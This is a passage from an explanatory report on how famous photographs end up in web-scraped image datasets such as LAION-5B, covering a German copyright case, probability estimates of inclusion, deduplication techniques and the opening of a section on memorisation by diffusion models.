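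The case reached the Federal Court of Justice on 3 September 2026. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training* (AFP, 2026), the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, whether or not anybody had trained a model on it. He confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question was whether it was justified. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

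Kneschke's argument is somewhat persuasive for a single comparison, but LAION made billions of them, and the statute refers to analysing "one or more" works. The research exception seems more open to dispute, because it depends on treating a dataset that companies used to build commercial products as the work of a research organisation. Kneschke is asking for an order to stop LAION from copying this one photograph to build training datasets. Even if he wins, the order would not apply to developers who have already downloaded the photograph or to models already trained on it.

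The German exceptions implement an EU directive, so the judges may have to send open questions to the EU's Court of Justice first. An adviser to that court recently considered the general exception in a case that a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, brought against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, and considered the questions about training inadmissible partly for that reason. The articles were on the open web and Google's chatbot apparently drew on them in its answers, but he still did not infer that they had been in the training data. He discussed training anyway and, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, thought the general exception usually covers it if developers avoid obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. His opinion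 does not bind the court, although the court often follows such opinions.

The Federal Court had not announced a decision date by the end of the September hearing. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (November 2026) gives the date as 17 December 2026. The court's May press release gives only the hearing date, so the December date is best treated as provisional.

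## Why the most widely circulated photographs are almost certainly included

A photograph is listed in LAION-5B if at least one of its copies has an entry. Most copies fail at some step, and the history teacher's copy of *Migrant Mother* could easily have been one of them. But a famous photograph has thousands of copies, and only one has to get through. The argument for inclusion has three premises and a conclusion:

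1. The photograph has a very large number of copies on the web.
2. Each copy has a small chance of becoming an entry in the dataset.
3. These chances are largely independent, meaning that when one copy fails, the others are no more likely to fail.
4. So at least one copy almost certainly becomes an entry.

How likely a given photograph is to be included depends on how many copies are online, how likely each copy is to be included, and how often the same cause excludes many copies at once.

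### How many copies there are

Smits and Ros counted web copies of the 26 photographs on Van der Hoeven's list. They uploaded each photograph to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-analysis service that returns the addresses of web pages showing all or part of a picture. The copies on those pages often differed slightly from the uploaded version, so they uploaded these copies too. These searches found more pages, including older ones that the first search had missed because Google's results skew towards recent pages.

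The study found 947,269 copies in all, and its journal version, *Distant reading 940,000 online circulations of 26 iconic photographs* (2023), dates them to between 1995 and 2020. *A Man on the Moon*, Neil Armstrong's 1969 picture of Buzz Aldrin, had 186,921 copies, *Guerrillero heroico* had 108,288 and *Afghan Girl* had 47,892. Half of the photographs had fewer than 20,000. *The Founding of the PRC*, Hou Bo's picture of Mao Zedong proclaiming the People's Republic of China in 1949, had the fewest, 2,865.

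The true numbers are probably higher. Google does not disclose what share of the web's pictures it has indexed, or what share of the indexed copies it returns. Smits and Ros also could not find pages that had gone offline before they searched, but this matters little because LAION could only use pictures that were still online in 2021.

Some errors go the other way. Part of the list was error pages and pages with almost no text, which Smits and Ros removed before analysing the wording around the pictures. Pages also disappear. Paris, Paris and Baumann estimate in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) that 27 per cent of the addresses on German university sites vanish each year. At that rate, only about 60 per cent of the copies from 2020 would still have been online when LAION was collecting a year and a half later.

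But new copies replace lost ones, and news events can bring an old photograph back into circulation. Smits and Ros found a cluster of *Tank Man* pages about the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020, thirty years after Jeff Widener took the picture. The counts are rough and more likely too low than too high.

### The chance for a single copy

To get into LAION-5B, a copy of a photograph first had to become a candidate, which meant that LAION found a link to it, with alt text, in Common Crawl's archive. The candidate then had to download successfully and pass the filters, as 11.7 per cent of LAION's links did. If 1 per cent of copies become candidates, the chance that a single copy is included is 0.01 × 0.117 = 0.00117, or a little more than one in a thousand.

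The 1 per cent is an assumption. In March, Allison (2025) asked Common Crawl's mailing list what share of the open web the archive covers (*CC as % of the web?*). Henry Thompson, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because websites now generate most pages on request and the number of possible pages has no limit. Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, described each crawl as a sample that is "by no means comprehensive".

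A more useful comparison is with Google's index, since Smits and Ros found their copies through Google. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that the index held "maybe" 400 billion documents in 2020 (*How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*). Google says only that it contains hundreds of billions of pages. A Common Crawl snapshot of 3 billion pages is 0.75 per cent of 400 billion. Since fewer than 40 per cent of web images have alt text, about 0.3 per cent of copies would become candidates from one snapshot.

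LAION must have read many snapshots, though, because it collected 50 billion links, and Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion pairs from all the snapshots between 2014 and 2022. Each new snapshot adds pages that earlier ones missed. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages, of which 479 million, or 23 per cent, were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. If each of ten snapshots after the first added only that share, the figure would rise from 0.3 per cent to 0.3 × (1 + 10 × 0.23), or about 1 per cent.

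A small study of online shops gives a similar result. Stolz and Hepp's *Towards Crawling the Web for Structured Data* compared Common Crawl's December 2014 snapshot with sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for search engines. Across 61 shops, the snapshot held an average of 21 product pages per shop, about 3 per cent of the 739 found through the sitemaps. Multiplying this by the 40 per cent of images with alt text gives 1.2 per cent. The figure is too high for the web as a whole because the study sampled only shops that Common Crawl had already reached. But a crawler is more likely to find a popular article about a famous photograph than a product page, which often has few links pointing to it.

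This evidence does not measure the chance directly, but it suggests that about 1 per cent is right and that 0.1 per cent is a reasonable pessimistic estimate.

### The formula

If each copy has a chance p of becoming an entry, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the copies are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one gets in is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

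and the expected number of entries is n × p. For *Afghan Girl*, 47,892 × 0.00117 gives about 56 expected entries, and the chance that there are none is less than one in a trillion trillion. *The Founding of the PRC* has about 3 expected entries and a 3.5 per cent chance of none. A family photograph that someone has posted on five web pages has a 0.6 per cent chance of being listed.

| Photograph | Copies | Expected entries, p = 0.00117 | Chance of inclusion | Expected entries, p = 0.000117 | Chance of inclusion |
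|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Man on the Moon* | 186,921 | 219 | over 99.99% | 22 | over 99.99% |
| *Guerrillero heroico* | 108,288 | 127 | over 99.99% | 13 | over 99.99% |
| *Afghan Girl* | 47,892 | 56 | over 99.99% | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| *The Founding of the PRC* | 2,865 | 3.4 | 96.5% | 0.34 | 28% |
| A picture with five copies | 5 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 0.0006 | 0.06% |

Making each copy's chance of inclusion ten times smaller hardly affects the most common photographs, but *The Founding of the PRC* goes from very likely to unlikely to be included. As a rule of thumb, a photograph with three expected entries has a 95 per cent chance of being included at least once. With p at 0.00117, that takes about 2,600 copies, and all 26 photographs have more. In the pessimistic case it takes about 25,600, and only 11 photographs have that many.

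The formula wrongly gives every copy the same chance of inclusion. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* describes how Common Crawl prioritizes domains that many other sites link to, and how its archive is heavily weighted towards English. A copy on the BBC's site therefore has a much better chance than one on a small Cambodian blog.

Unequal chances of inclusion do not by themselves weaken the argument, because for a given average they make it slightly less likely that every copy is missed. Suppose two independent copies have chances of 10 and 30 per cent. The probability that both are missed is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, compared with 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, if each had the average chance of 20 per cent. The same is true for any number of independent copies.

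The average does matter, however, and it may differ between photographs. Many copies of *The Founding of the PRC* are presumably on Chinese-language pages, which Common Crawl covers less well than English ones, so its real p could be well below that of *Migrant Mother*. Its count may also be too low if Google's index covers Chinese sites poorly.

### Copies that fail together

The weakest premise is that each copy's inclusion is independent of the others, since copies on the same website are often included or excluded together. If a newspaper's publishing software leaves the alt text blank, every photograph on its site lacks it. If the publisher blocks Common Crawl's crawler, all its pages are missing. Common Crawl now publishes a registry of legal requests from publishers to leave out their sites, and each request can remove a whole site's pages.

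Crawling is also uneven between sites. The snapshot that Stolz and Hepp examined contained one page from a florist's site whose sitemap listed 431, and 9,996 pages from a hotel's site whose sitemap listed 63. Nearly all the hotel's pages came from an events calendar. If the hotel had shown a famous photograph at the top of every page, Smits and Ros could have counted thousands of copies that all depended on the crawler's coverage of one site.

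Reading more snapshots expands coverage of pages more than coverage of sites. *ClueWeb22* (2022) compared Common Crawl's snapshots from July and August 2022 and found that they contained mostly different pages but largely the same domains. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) fitted a statistical model to Common Crawl's snapshots from 2020 to 2025. In the best fit, about 40 per cent of the domains form a stable core that every crawl visits, while the rest come and go. Additional snapshots therefore give copies on the core sites more chances to be included, but don't help with copies on sites that the crawler never reaches.

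Suppose, as an extreme case, that the copies of *Afghan Girl* come in groups of ten, and each group is included or excluded as a whole. There are then about 4,789 independent chances of inclusion instead of 47,892. The expected number of entries is still 56, but the chance of having none rises to 0.4 per cent, the same as if p were ten times smaller. With groups of a hundred, there are about 479 independent chances, and the chance that the photograph is included at all falls to 43 per cent.

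Some copies of a photograph on a website may be included while others are not. Even on a site that Common Crawl visits and that has good alt text, the crawler skips some pages and CLIP rejects some captions. Still, a photograph with 3,000 copies on 2,000 sites is much more likely to be included than one with 3,000 copies on 20 sites. The number of websites is therefore a better guide to inclusion than the number of pages.

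A filter based on what the picture shows is more serious, because it can reject every copy. *Accidental Napalm*, Nick Ut's photograph of children fleeing an attack in Vietnam, shows a naked nine-year-old girl, Kim Phuc. In 2016 Facebook removed it under its nudity rules after the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten posted it. The formula gives 45 expected entries for the photograph's 38,619 copies. But Schuhmann and colleagues filtered out content they judged illegal by comparing CLIP embeddings, and copies of one photograph have nearly identical embeddings. If their filter had misclassified the picture as abuse material, it would probably have rejected almost every copy.

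If a filter rejects the photograph itself with probability f, the formula for the chance of inclusion becomes (1 − f) × (1 − (1 − p)^n). If f is 0.5, the chance cannot exceed 50 per cent, even with a billion copies.

LAION's software flagged about 3 per cent of the dataset's pictures as pornographic or sexualised, and a developer who excludes them all could lose *Accidental Napalm* entirely. Filters for violence could also eliminate *Saigon Execution*, Eddie Adams's picture of a South Vietnamese general shooting a prisoner, and the photograph of Alan Kurdi.

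Censorship is another common cause of missing photographs. Chinese authorities remove *Tank Man* from websites in China, so a dataset collected only from Chinese sites might well lack it, even though Smits and Ros found 63,182 copies on the web as a whole.

The dependence sometimes helps a photograph. If CLIP already connects a picture with its title, as it probably does for the best-known ones, every copy captioned with that title is more likely to be included.

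### The check against LAION-5B

For LAION-5B, a check of the dataset also supports this argument. Van Noord and Garcia report in a footnote that they verified that all 26 photographs are in the dataset. The footnote does not include their method or the number of entries they found for each photograph, but the result is still strong evidence. The 26 include *The Founding of the PRC*, which had a small chance of being absent according to the formula, and *Accidental Napalm*, which LAION's filter for illegal content could have removed.

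Other parts of their study support this. They searched LAION-5B for each photograph's name with Have I Been Trained, a public search tool, and found many pictures similar to the original. They also added the 26 photographs to a database of a million images, some generated and the rest drawn at random from LAION-400M, to make sure each was present. One of them, *The Vulture and the Little Girl*, Kevin Carter's 1993 picture from the famine in Sudan, appeared twice because the random sample already contained a copy.

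This find would be somewhat surprising if the formula's numbers were exact. At p = 0.00117, the 26 photographs together would have about 1,100 entries in LAION-5B, and a random million pairs from it would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them. A single find is weak evidence, but it suggests that the real numbers are higher than the formula's, if they differ at all.

The check also helps with the uncertain value of p. If the copies are independent and p is 0.00117, the chance that all 26 photographs are listed is about 92 per cent. In the pessimistic case, where p is ten times smaller, about five should be missing, and the chance of finding all 26 is about one in 1,800. That case therefore does not fit what van Noord and Garcia found, unless the photographs have many more copies than Smits and Ros counted. The formula depends almost entirely on n × p, so the check cannot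 show whether n or p is larger than the pessimistic case assumes.

A model is less likely to have trained on a photograph than LAION-5B is to include it, and the difference is larger for rarer photographs. The first stage of Stable Diffusion's training used about 8 per cent of LAION-5B, all from the English part. If the same proportion of each photograph's entries was used, the expected number for *Afghan Girl* drops from 56 to between four and five, which still leaves a 99 per cent chance that the model trained on at least one. The expected number for *The Founding of the PRC* drops to 0.28, which leaves a chance of about one in four. Later stages of training, which used smaller selections, would raise the chances for both.

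### Datasets that outsiders cannot search

Most developers of image generators do not publish their training data. Van Noord and Garcia call it "unavoidable" that widely reproduced pictures are in the large web-scraped datasets used to train these models, although they acknowledge that closed models are much harder to investigate. For a closed dataset, the inference is based on what is known about how the developer collected it.

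If a developer collected pairs the way LAION did, p is proportional to the size of the dataset. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, 7 per cent as many as LAION-5B contains, which would lower p to 0.00008. *Afghan Girl* would still have a 98 per cent chance of inclusion, but *The Founding of the PRC* would have only about a one in five chance. The real chances may be higher, because OpenAI's search queries probably favoured famous pictures.

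For the largest private datasets, which Hochlehnert and colleagues put at 100 billion pairs or more, p would rise to about 0.02. *The Founding of the PRC* would then be expected to have 57 entries, and even the family photograph with five copies would have about a 10 per cent chance of inclusion.

Who crawls the pages also affects which photographs are included. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main engineer and reviewed how companies collect text for language models. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, while almost everyone else who discloses their sources relies on Common Crawl. A company with its own crawler is not limited to Common Crawl's sample and can look for pictures directly. If anything, this makes the photographs on the list more likely to be present,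 though outsiders cannot see what the company later removes.

Removing duplicates does not normally remove a photograph from a dataset, because a developer who discards 55 of 56 identical copies still has one. Content filters can remove it, as can a deliberate decision to exclude news photographs or a particular agency's pictures. For example, a developer who has settled a lawsuit with an agency might remove the agency's entire archive. A famous photograph was very probably in the material a company collected from the web. If the company's filters are unknown, it is somewhat less certain that the photograph was still there when training began.

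Evan Vucci's photograph of Donald Trump raising his fist after the shooting in Butler, Pennsylvania, dates from July 2024, so it cannot be in LAION-5B, which LAION finished in 2022. Whether a recently famous photograph is likely to be in a dataset depends on how many copies existed when the developer collected the data, not on how many exist now.

The argument applies only to generators trained on the open web. According to gen-ai.news' *Canva Releases AI Image Generator That Wasn’t Trained on Photographs* (2026), which summarises a PetaPixel report, Adobe trained Firefly on licensed pictures from Adobe Stock and on public-domain material. *Afghan Girl* is under copyright, so its 47,892 web copies are no reason to think that Adobe used it. *Migrant Mother* is in the public domain because Lange took it for a US government agency. Adobe may well have included it, but the reason would be its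 legal status rather than its popularity.

Canva, the online design platform, released an image generator in October 2026 and trained it on design templates instead of photographs. A famous picture could still have entered through a template that contains it, such as a poster for a history class. Whether one did depends on what is in Canva's template library, which can't be determined by counting copies on the web.

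## Duplicates, over-representation and deduplication

By the estimate above, *A Man on the Moon* has about 219 entries in LAION-5B, while most pictures on the web have one or none. A training procedure that draws entries at random will therefore process Armstrong's photograph far more often than an ordinary picture. Many developers reduce this difference by removing duplicates before training. How many copies of a famous photograph remain depends on which files their software treats as the same picture.

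### Types of duplicate and how software finds them

An exact duplicate is a byte-for-byte copy of a file at another address. A near duplicate is a resized, recompressed, cropped or recoloured copy of the same picture. A semantic duplicate is a different picture with the same content, such as another photographer's shot of the man and the tanks in Beijing. Researchers do not all use these terms the same way. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) use "semantic duplicates" for crops and recoloured versions of one image, and call photographs of different golden retrievers in different parks "semantically redundant".

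File hashes find exact duplicates. The hash function SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 256 bits, and two files with the same string are, for practical purposes, identical. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) used it to confirm that no exact duplicates remained in *GPIC*, a dataset of openly licensed pictures. The method is fast but misses near-duplicates. Saving an 85 KB copy of *Migrant Mother* with slightly more compression changes its hash completely.

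A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), a dataset drawn mostly from LAION-5B and COYO-700M, used a version that shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels and breaks it into wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. The hash keeps the 64 broadest patterns and writes 1 for those with values above the median and 0 for the others. The software then counts how many of the 64 digits differ between two pictures. For the teacher's re-saved file, that count would be close to zero.

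Cropping, mirroring or recolouring a picture can make its hash as different from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. Unrelated pictures can also have nearly identical hashes. Aubin and colleagues found a shoe, a pill icon and a memory card grouped together, with hashes that differed by only one digit, because each was a small object on a white background.

Copy-detection embeddings handle such edits better. The most common is SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), a neural network trained to give edited versions of a picture similar embeddings. Aubin and colleagues treated a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more as a match, and the pairs they inspected above that value were consistently crops, flips, colour shifts and watermarked versions. Chandrasegaran and colleagues needed a much stricter threshold for their pictures, most of which came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Even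 pairs above 0.95 could be distinct photographs, probably because people upload several shots of the same moment.

SSCD is mostly insensitive to the words in a picture. Two bar charts with the same design but different data scored 0.92, and two quotations printed beside the same portrait scored 0.91. For the same reason, two memes with different jokes printed on *Migrant Mother* could easily count as one picture.

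CLIP embeddings can also reveal semantic duplicates, because CLIP learned to match pictures with descriptions of their content. When Abbas and colleagues sorted pairs of images by similarity, the pairs with scores closest to 1 looked identical. Pairs with slightly lower scores were versions of the same picture with different margins, crops or colours, and pairs with even lower scores were different pictures of similar things. The threshold a developer picks therefore determines what counts as a duplicate.

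### Searching billions of pictures

Comparing two embeddings takes almost no time, but a collection of n pictures has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs. LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, has 2.32 billion entries and so about 2.7 × 10^18 pairs. Comparing them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 85 years.

The usual solution is to sort the embeddings into clusters and compare only pictures in the same cluster. Abbas and colleagues used 50,000 clusters for 440 million pictures, which reduced the number of comparisons from about 190 quadrillion to under 5 trillion. This misses duplicates that fall into different clusters. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a test with 1,024 clusters found 85 per cent of duplicate pairs. Clustering the data five times in different ways, and comparing pictures that shared a cluster in any of the five, found 97 per cent.

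An inverted-file index uses the same idea for searching. It assigns each embedding to the list of its nearest cluster centre, and a search covers only the lists whose centres are closest to the query. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SieveIVF* on four sets of 10 million pictures from the training data of Tencent's Hunyuan models. Each index had 2,400 lists. In three of the sets, the eight closest lists held more than 99.7 per cent of the closest matches, and between 67 and 91 per cent of the pictures had no match. Their software therefore stops searching for a picture's matches after eight lists in a row without one, which made the search four to eight times faster with a small loss of matches.

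Memory is the other obstacle. A CLIP embedding has 1,024 numbers, so at two bytes per number LAION-2B needs about 4.8 terabytes. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) first trained small networks to reduce each embedding to 128 numbers while keeping similar pictures close together. They then applied product quantisation, which cuts the 128 numbers into blocks and replaces each block with the nearest of 256 standard blocks. The index records only which standard block was chosen, which takes one byte. With four blocks, a picture takes four bytes and the whole collection about 9 gigabytes. The search took several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

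### How many duplicates LAION-2B contains

Compression distorts distances, and Webster and colleagues found that no fixed threshold worked for the whole collection. They relied instead on the fact that identical pictures have the same compressed version. If x is the picture in question and y a possible duplicate, the distance from x to y's compressed version should nearly equal the distance from x to its own. They accepted y as a duplicate if

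|d(x, x) − d(x, y)| / d(x, x) < 0.01

where d(x, y) is the distance from x to the compressed version of y. Suppose d(x, x) is 0.500. A candidate at 0.503 differs by 0.6 per cent and counts as a duplicate, while one at 0.520 differs by 4 per cent and does not. The software went through the dataset in order and linked each duplicate to an earlier entry.

Three versions of the index found 625, 640 and 682 million duplicates. Webster and colleagues put the total at roughly 700 million, or about a third of the dataset, although 682 million is closer to 29 per cent. They checked 100,000 of the pictures marked as duplicates against the uncompressed embeddings and confirmed 91 or 92 per cent. At that rate, about 620 million of the 682 million are real duplicates.

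The check is limited because it relied on CLIP rather than on people looking at each pair. Webster and colleagues also expect that their method misses some duplicates. Still, the total agrees fairly well with a separate measurement. Abbas and colleagues took 440 million image-text pairs that other researchers had selected from LAION-2B and kept only one image from each group with a similarity of 0.97 or more, which removed 28 per cent of the pairs.

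### Which pictures repeat most often

Most duplicated pictures have only a few copies, but a small number have thousands. Webster and colleagues show one picture with more than 5,000 entries and another with 2,000. In the smaller collection that Abbas and colleagues studied, one cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and another held about 318,000 copies of an icon reading "Image not found".

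Abbas and colleagues also found many product photographs, which appear in several online shops with slightly different margins and captions. *Xuanwu* (2026) gives white-background product pictures and selfies as examples of the most frequent clusters in the data for a Chinese model that analyses online content. Press pictures are also duplicated. One of the hundred highly duplicated pictures that Webster and colleagues examined showed Sylvester Stallone, with a German headline about his next films as its caption.

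The evidence on stock photographs is weaker. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.42 million pictures hosted by stock agencies and similar sites, including 1.45 million from Dreamstime alone. This count shows how many pictures these sites supply, but not how often each one appears.

Nobody seems to have published the number of entries for any of the 26 iconic photographs. The earlier estimate of 219 entries for *A Man on the Moon* covers all languages, and about 87 of those would be in LAION-2B, the English part. To match the picture with more than 5,000 entries, LAION-2B would have to include one in 37 of the copies that Smits and Ros found, but the estimate implies about one in 2,100. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, *A Man on the Moon*, the most widely copied photograph on the list, would have under 900 English entries. Iconic photographs are therefore probably far more common in the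 dataset than ordinary pictures but far less common than flags, placeholders and the most repeated advertising.

### Over-representation as a share of training

A picture's over-representation is easiest to measure by its share of training. If m of a dataset's N entries show the picture and training draws entries at random, then on average m/N of the entries drawn show it. Each training step uses a batch of entries, so this share and the batch size determine how many steps usually pass before the picture comes up again.

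The table uses 160 million entries, the figure Carlini and colleagues give for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. It assumes a run of 500,000 steps of 2,048 pictures each, or about six passes through the data.

| Entries showing the picture | Share of training | Average gap between appearances | Appearances in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 160 million | 78,125 steps | 6 |
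| 100 | 1 in 1.6 million | 781 steps | 640 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 16 steps | 32,000 |

A picture with 5,000 entries has thousands of times as many chances to affect the model's weights as a picture with one entry. Webster and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion reproduces some of the most duplicated pictures.

### What deduplication leaves of a famous photograph

Suppose 100 entries in a dataset of 160 million show *Migrant Mother*. Some are identical files, and the rest are resized scans, crops, colourised versions, memes, book covers and history slides. Comparing file hashes reduces each set of identical files to one. Perceptual hashing then removes most of the resized and recompressed versions, but many of the crops and colourised versions remain.

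SSCD removes most of those as well. It is less effective when the photograph fills only part of the image. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, pasted parts of 100 well-known images into other images and compared the results with the originals. The SSCD similarity averaged 0.63 when the pasted part covered half of the image and 0.22 when it covered a quarter. Both averages are below the threshold of 0.75, so a slide with *Migrant Mother* on its left half would usually stay in the dataset.

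If deduplication removes all but one of the photograph's files and shrinks the whole dataset by 30 per cent, the photograph's share falls from 1 in 1.6 million to 1 in 112 million, a factor of 70. If ten distinct versions survive, their combined share falls by a factor of seven.

Which file the software keeps also matters. Aubin and colleagues kept the one with the highest resolution and attractiveness score. Abbas and colleagues kept the picture least typical of its cluster, though keeping a random one gave almost the same accuracy. Because their method ignored captions, it might well keep the copy of *Migrant Mother* captioned "Great Depression lesson" and remove every entry with the photograph's title.

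Filters applied after deduplication can remove the last copy of a photograph. In *MONET*, Aubin and colleagues deduplicated first, then removed pictures from Getty, Reuters and other agencies, along with those that had watermarks. If the sharpest file of a press photograph came from an agency's website, the software would keep that file, discard the copies on blogs, and then remove the agency's file. The photograph would be missing from the dataset even though the blog copies would have passed every filter.

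### What developers do

Earlier versions of DALL·E 2, the image generator OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes reproduced training pictures. OpenAI tested 50,000 prompts from its training data and found a few hundred cases. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near duplicates, such as a clock that might appear with its hands at one o'clock, two o'clock and so on. OpenAI then removed all but one picture from each group of similar ones, which cut almost a quarter of the data. Human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset, and when OpenAI repeated the test, it found no reproduced pictures.

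The results from a sample of 50,000 prompts are good evidence that deduplication prevents most reproduction, but they show little about iconic photographs. The sample was drawn from hundreds of millions of pairs and probably included few or none of them.

Deduplication also saves money, as Abbas and colleagues showed by training CLIP models on reduced versions of their 440 million pairs. Cutting 37 per cent of the data did not lower accuracy on ImageNet. Cutting half lowered it from 68.7 to 68.3 per cent but raised the average over 24 tests from 54.1 to 54.6. Removing the same amount at random lowered accuracy much more. Finding the duplicates took about 1 per cent of the computing time needed to train on the full dataset. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used this method to make the reduced dataset of 199 million pictures described earlier.

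With 37 per cent of the data removed, accuracy rose by 15 points on one test and fell by 6 on another. The tests mostly involve sorting pictures into categories such as animals, cars or handwritten digits, so a model could lose every trace of *Tank Man* without scoring lower on any of them.

Deduplication is now a standard part of preparing data for image generators. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that removes duplicate and near-duplicate pairs. For *Nucleus-Image* (2026), hashing typically removed 3 to 5 per cent of a crawled collection, and a search for near duplicates removed about 8 per cent more. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports sorting SSCD embeddings into 16,000 clusters and searching each cluster for duplicates, which removed about 20 per cent of the images. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes separate stages for exact, near and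 semantic duplicates.

Open datasets show a similar range. Aubin and colleagues removed about 27 million of roughly 141 million pictures, or 19 per cent. The first stage, which compared web addresses and perceptual hashes within each source, removed most of these, and SSCD found 5.2 million more. Chandrasegaran and colleagues removed about 8 per cent. They wanted to keep as many openly licensed pictures as possible, so they deleted one of a pair only when the similarity was above 0.9625. They also kept only one picture from any group of five or more linked by similarities above 0.90. This second rule would affect famous photographs most, since their copies are likely to form large groups.

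Filtering beyond deduplication can make a model worse. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares a model trained on a deduplicated version of Re-LAION-5B with one trained on the same data after an additional quality filter. The second model was worse overall and scored 0.12 for rendering text, compared with 0.52 for the first, so the developers dropped the extra filter.

### The objection that deduplication erases culture

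Cetinic (2022), in *The Myth of Culturally Agnostic AI Models*, argues that removing pictures that appear many times breaks links between phrases and pictures that people share only because of their culture. Many people who read the words "Starry Night" think of Van Gogh's painting, for instance, because they have seen it on many websites, posters and T-shirts, and a model can learn the same association from the same repetition. Cetinic values models that learn these associations as records of a culture, and a model that takes every title literally is less useful for that purpose.

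To illustrate the point, she gave DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion the same prompts, including "Starry night", "Dark side of the moon" and "The garden of earthly delights". Stable Diffusion kept the connections to the painting, the Pink Floyd album and the Bosch triptych, while DALL·E 2 tended to show what the words literally describe. The comparison is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of deduplication, because the two models also differed in design, training data and content filters.

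OpenAI had practical reasons for deduplicating, including copyright and the privacy of people in the pictures. Its evaluators preferred the deduplicated model, which shows that the model did not get worse overall. But this does not answer Cetinic's objection, since evaluators could prefer a model even if it can no longer reproduce Van Gogh's work.

Her later work with De Rosa Palmini suggests that deduplication erases less than she feared. They searched LAION-400M for *The Starry Night* and removed near duplicates with SSCD at a threshold of 0.90. Posters, mugs, tote bags and T-shirts with the painting on them remained, and these still link the title to swirling skies and a dark cypress. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2, a model trained on deduplicated data. Given only the titles of 374 well-known artworks, album covers and photographs, it produced a recognisable version about 49 per cent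 of the time. Three of the other four models did better and one did worse.

The number of related pictures left in the data correlated only weakly with recognition (0.16). Recognition correlated more strongly with how unusual the title was (0.50). Repetition may still matter, because the count excluded near duplicates and LAION-400M only approximates the data used to train Stable Diffusion 2.

Replacing web captions with model-written ones may do as much as deduplication to erase the connection between a picture and its title. Aubin and colleagues had several models write new descriptions for their pictures. One model described a picture captioned "Stormy Seas off the West Coast" on the web as a black and white painting of a stormy sky over the ocean. A model trained only on descriptions like this could learn what *Migrant Mother* looks like without learning its name.

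Cetinic's objection probably applies more to news photographs than to *The Starry Night*. *Guerrillero heroico* appears on posters, shirts and murals that differ enough to survive deduplication, but *The Founding of the PRC* probably circulates mostly as near-identical files, and deduplication would leave only one or two of them. A developer could keep one file and give it more weight in training, as OpenAI did for groups of pictures that its content filters had made too rare. However, a weight of 100 has much the same effect as 100 duplicates, so the risk of memorisation would return. Keeping several visibly different versions, each with its own caption, seems more promising, because the title would appear often in training without the same file appearing every time.

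## How repeated images come to be memorised

Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorisation, but it does not fully determine which images a model reproduces. Stable Diffusion does not reproduce some pictures that have thousands of entries in its training data, while another model has reproduced pictures that had only one. Whether a famous photograph is memorised also depends on its captions and on the model.

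### Defining memorisation

Nasr and colleagues define memorisation with two numbers, a distance δ and a count k. They call a training picture extractable if an efficient procedure can get the model to output something within δ of it. The procedure may use the picture's caption but not the picture itself, since otherwise it could just have the model copy its input. The distance is the pixel measure described earlier, which runs from 0 to 1. For Stable Diffusion they set δ at 0.15, so a typical pixel may be off by about 15 per cent of the range from black to white. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

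A model has memorised a picture at a given k if the picture is extractable and at most k training pictures lie within δ of it. The count of nearby pictures uses a stricter distance of 0.1. If *Migrant Mother* has 100 near duplicates, a replica of it counts at k = 100 but not at k = 50. Memorisation at a small k is more surprising and more worrying because it means the model can reproduce even a rare picture.

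This definition excludes the new but recognisable picture of Barack Obama mentioned earlier, because its distance from every training picture was at least twice the limit. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that such a picture could still violate someone's privacy. The definition would also miss a mirrored or cropped replica, because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity after such changes.

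### The search for replicas in 2023

Nasr and colleagues expected Stable Diffusion 1.4 to reproduce some of the pictures repeated in its training data, so they used CLIP embeddings to find the 350,000 most duplicated ones. They prompted the model with each picture's caption to generate 500 images, each starting from different random noise, for a total of 175 million images.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" describes a search for captions that kept producing the same image. A prompt such as "a dog in the snow" normally gives a different dog for each starting noise, so if at least 10 of the 500 images generated from a caption were nearly identical, the model was probably reproducing a training picture. To compare two images, the software cut each into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of tiles, because two unrelated images on plain grey backgrounds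 can have a small pixel distance overall.

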